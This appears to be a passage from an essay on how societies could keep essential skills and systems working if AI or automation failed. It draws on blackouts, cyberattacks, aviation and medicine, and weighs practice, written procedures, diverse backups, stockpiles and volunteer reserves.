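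No real failure has come close to this scenario. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity within seconds, after a rise in voltage made power stations disconnect one after another. Investigators found no sign of a cyberattack, and there is no evidence that AI was involved. Portugal's grid was working again soon after midnight and Spain's by about four in the morning, roughly 16 hours after the failure.

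Most power stations need electricity to start, so the grid operators began with plants that can start by themselves, many of them hydroelectric, and with supplies from France and Morocco. They then reconnected one area at a time, adding just enough customers to balance the supply. Hospitals ran on diesel generators and police directed traffic by hand. Computers and telephones helped with all of this, but the recovery also depended on people who understood the grid and had prepared for a restart.

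In December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. The companies could no longer control their substations remotely, so they sent staff to close the switches by hand. Most customers had power again within about six hours. This was possible because the switches still had manual controls and the companies still employed people who knew where to find them.

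### How much of the maintenance AI does

AI now does a large share of writing and changing software. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional software engineers twice, six months apart, and 95 people answered both times. They found that 82% were spending less time writing code, and that engineers were moving from creating software to directing and checking the AI's work. Rohde reports that AI has written about 90% of the code for Claude Code, an Anthropic programming tool.

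Engineers who check code still need to understand it, and in Shen and Tamkin's study, the participants who used AI fell furthest behind in finding errors. But most experienced programmers today learned their trade before AI could write whole programs. If every AI model went offline tomorrow, software companies would slow down and some engineers would struggle with code they had never read, but the companies could keep essential systems running. The situation will be different when the people checking code have never worked without AI.

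People still do nearly all physical maintenance. An AI system may predict that a pump is about to fail, but an engineer usually replaces it. Without the AI, pumps would break down more often and repairs would take longer, but people could still repair them.

In the cases so far, people lost skills but did not become irrecoverably dependent, because somebody restored the service or managed without it before the loss did grave harm on a large scale. In most of these cases, people elsewhere still had the skill. A fully automated society might have no such people, so present cases can't show how it would cope.

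### Practising without the machine

Regular practice is the most direct safeguard. It seems to work for pilots, since those who had flown by hand more recently did so better. It can also be inexpensive. *Flying the Needles* suggests moving pilots between long-haul and short-haul flights so that they practise during their normal work.

Even in aviation, practice took a long time to become a priority. *Flight rules for clinical AI* describes decades of accident investigations before manufacturers and policymakers accepted that safety required investment in people as well as technology. Training gaps remained in 2009, when an Air France airliner crashed into the Atlantic after faulty speed readings caused the autopilot to disconnect. Investigators listed the crew's lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude among the causes, according to *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine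 Navigation Systems*. Pilots who are free to practice may still avoid it. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* reports that some fear the airline's monitoring system will flag their mistakes.

In the Polish study, doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after their clinics introduced it. If the fall in detection was a real loss of skill, working without AI almost half the time wasn't enough to prevent it, and most organisations would pay for far less practice than that.

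Practicing without machines can also harm the public. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 39.5% of patients with AI and 31.9% before they had it. If the whole difference came from the AI, they would find polyps in about eight fewer patients for every 100 colonoscopies they did without it to keep in practice. Simulators avoid this problem but may not include the fault that eventually occurs.

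Keeping emergency skills in practice would cost a modest amount. In the example of 20,000 people who each practise for 200 hours a year, their time would cost £120 million a year at £30 an hour, or £20 for each of the country's six million adults. Training equipment would add to this. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) also recommends rehearsing periods when AI is unavailable and giving less experienced workers regular tasks to do without it. The proposals are sensible, but nobody has yet shown how well they work.

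### Written procedures and spare systems

Written procedures take little more than time to write and update. They help most when the reader already has some experience. The Fogbank engineers would have benefited from better records, but those records would still have left out an impurity that nobody knew was important. Before retiring the old method, firms could test their instructions by giving them to someone who has never done the job and seeing where that person gets stuck. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, proposes a checklist for withdrawing an AI system, partly because switching it off doesn't bring back the skills it replaced.

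Spare systems from different suppliers protect against a fault in any one system. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, not caused by AI, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Computers that ran other security software kept working, while technicians had to repair many of the crashed ones one at a time. A hospital that used CrowdStrike on some computers and another company's software on the rest could have kept some running, but would have had to pay for and maintain two systems.

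Two suppliers may still make the same mistake. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same program. In a million tests, several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have by chance, because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

Suppose two systems each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same year once in 10,000 years. If a tenth of each system's failures come from a cause they share, the chance is:

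0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108

That is about once in 900 years, so even a small overlap makes a double failure roughly eleven times as likely. Systems written by AI models could overlap more if the models learned from much the same code. Manual controls are a useful backup because a software fault can't disable a handle that someone turns. But they add to the cost of each machine and are worthless unless somebody knows how to use them.

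### Stocks and trained reserves

Stockpiles give people time to repair a system or relearn a skill. An adult can get 2,100 kilocalories a day from about 0.6 kilograms of wheat, or roughly 225 kilograms a year. At $250 a tonne, a year's supply costs about $56. Supplying eight billion people for a year would take 1.8 billion tonnes and cost $450 billion, not counting storage. People would also need other foods to stay healthy. The world's farmers harvest around three billion tonnes of cereals a year, so governments would have to build the reserve over many years to avoid driving up the price of bread.

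Finland and Switzerland store several months' supply of some essential foods, which shows that a rich country can do it. A year's reserve would help greatly if a failure took six months to repair, but it wouldn't be enough if people had to spend four years learning how to repair it.

Somebody also has to be ready to do the repairs. The best evidence that volunteers could take on much of this work is the Technisches Hilfswerk (THW), Germany's federal agency for technical relief, which has more than 80,000 volunteers and a much smaller paid staff. The volunteers train in their spare time to do hard, technical and often dirty work, such as pumping out floodwater, purifying drinking water and setting up emergency power.

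THW volunteers work in teams, use impressive equipment and go to real emergencies, where the people they help can thank them. Someone who practises restarting an automated waterworks might have none of this. Many THW volunteers also work as electricians or mechanics, so they keep up part of their skill on the job. In a society without such jobs, volunteers would have to learn everything in their spare time, from instructors who might never have done the work themselves. Until 2011, young men could join the THW instead of doing military service, so not everyone in it then was there entirely by choice.

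A society without compulsory jobs could offer its reserves the same kind of companionship and respect, and let them run a real waterworks or power station by hand for a week each year instead of repeating drills. Volunteers already do similar work on heritage railways, where they drive and repair steam engines for pleasure. It is harder to attract people to chlorine pumps than to steam engines, so the society would probably have to pay some of its reserves well.

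If pay didn't attract enough people, the remaining option would be compulsory service. Switzerland already requires some men who don't do military service to serve in civil protection, which prepares for disasters. A few weeks of training over a lifetime would be a small burden compared with a career, and it could preserve essential skills. But people would do it because the law required it.
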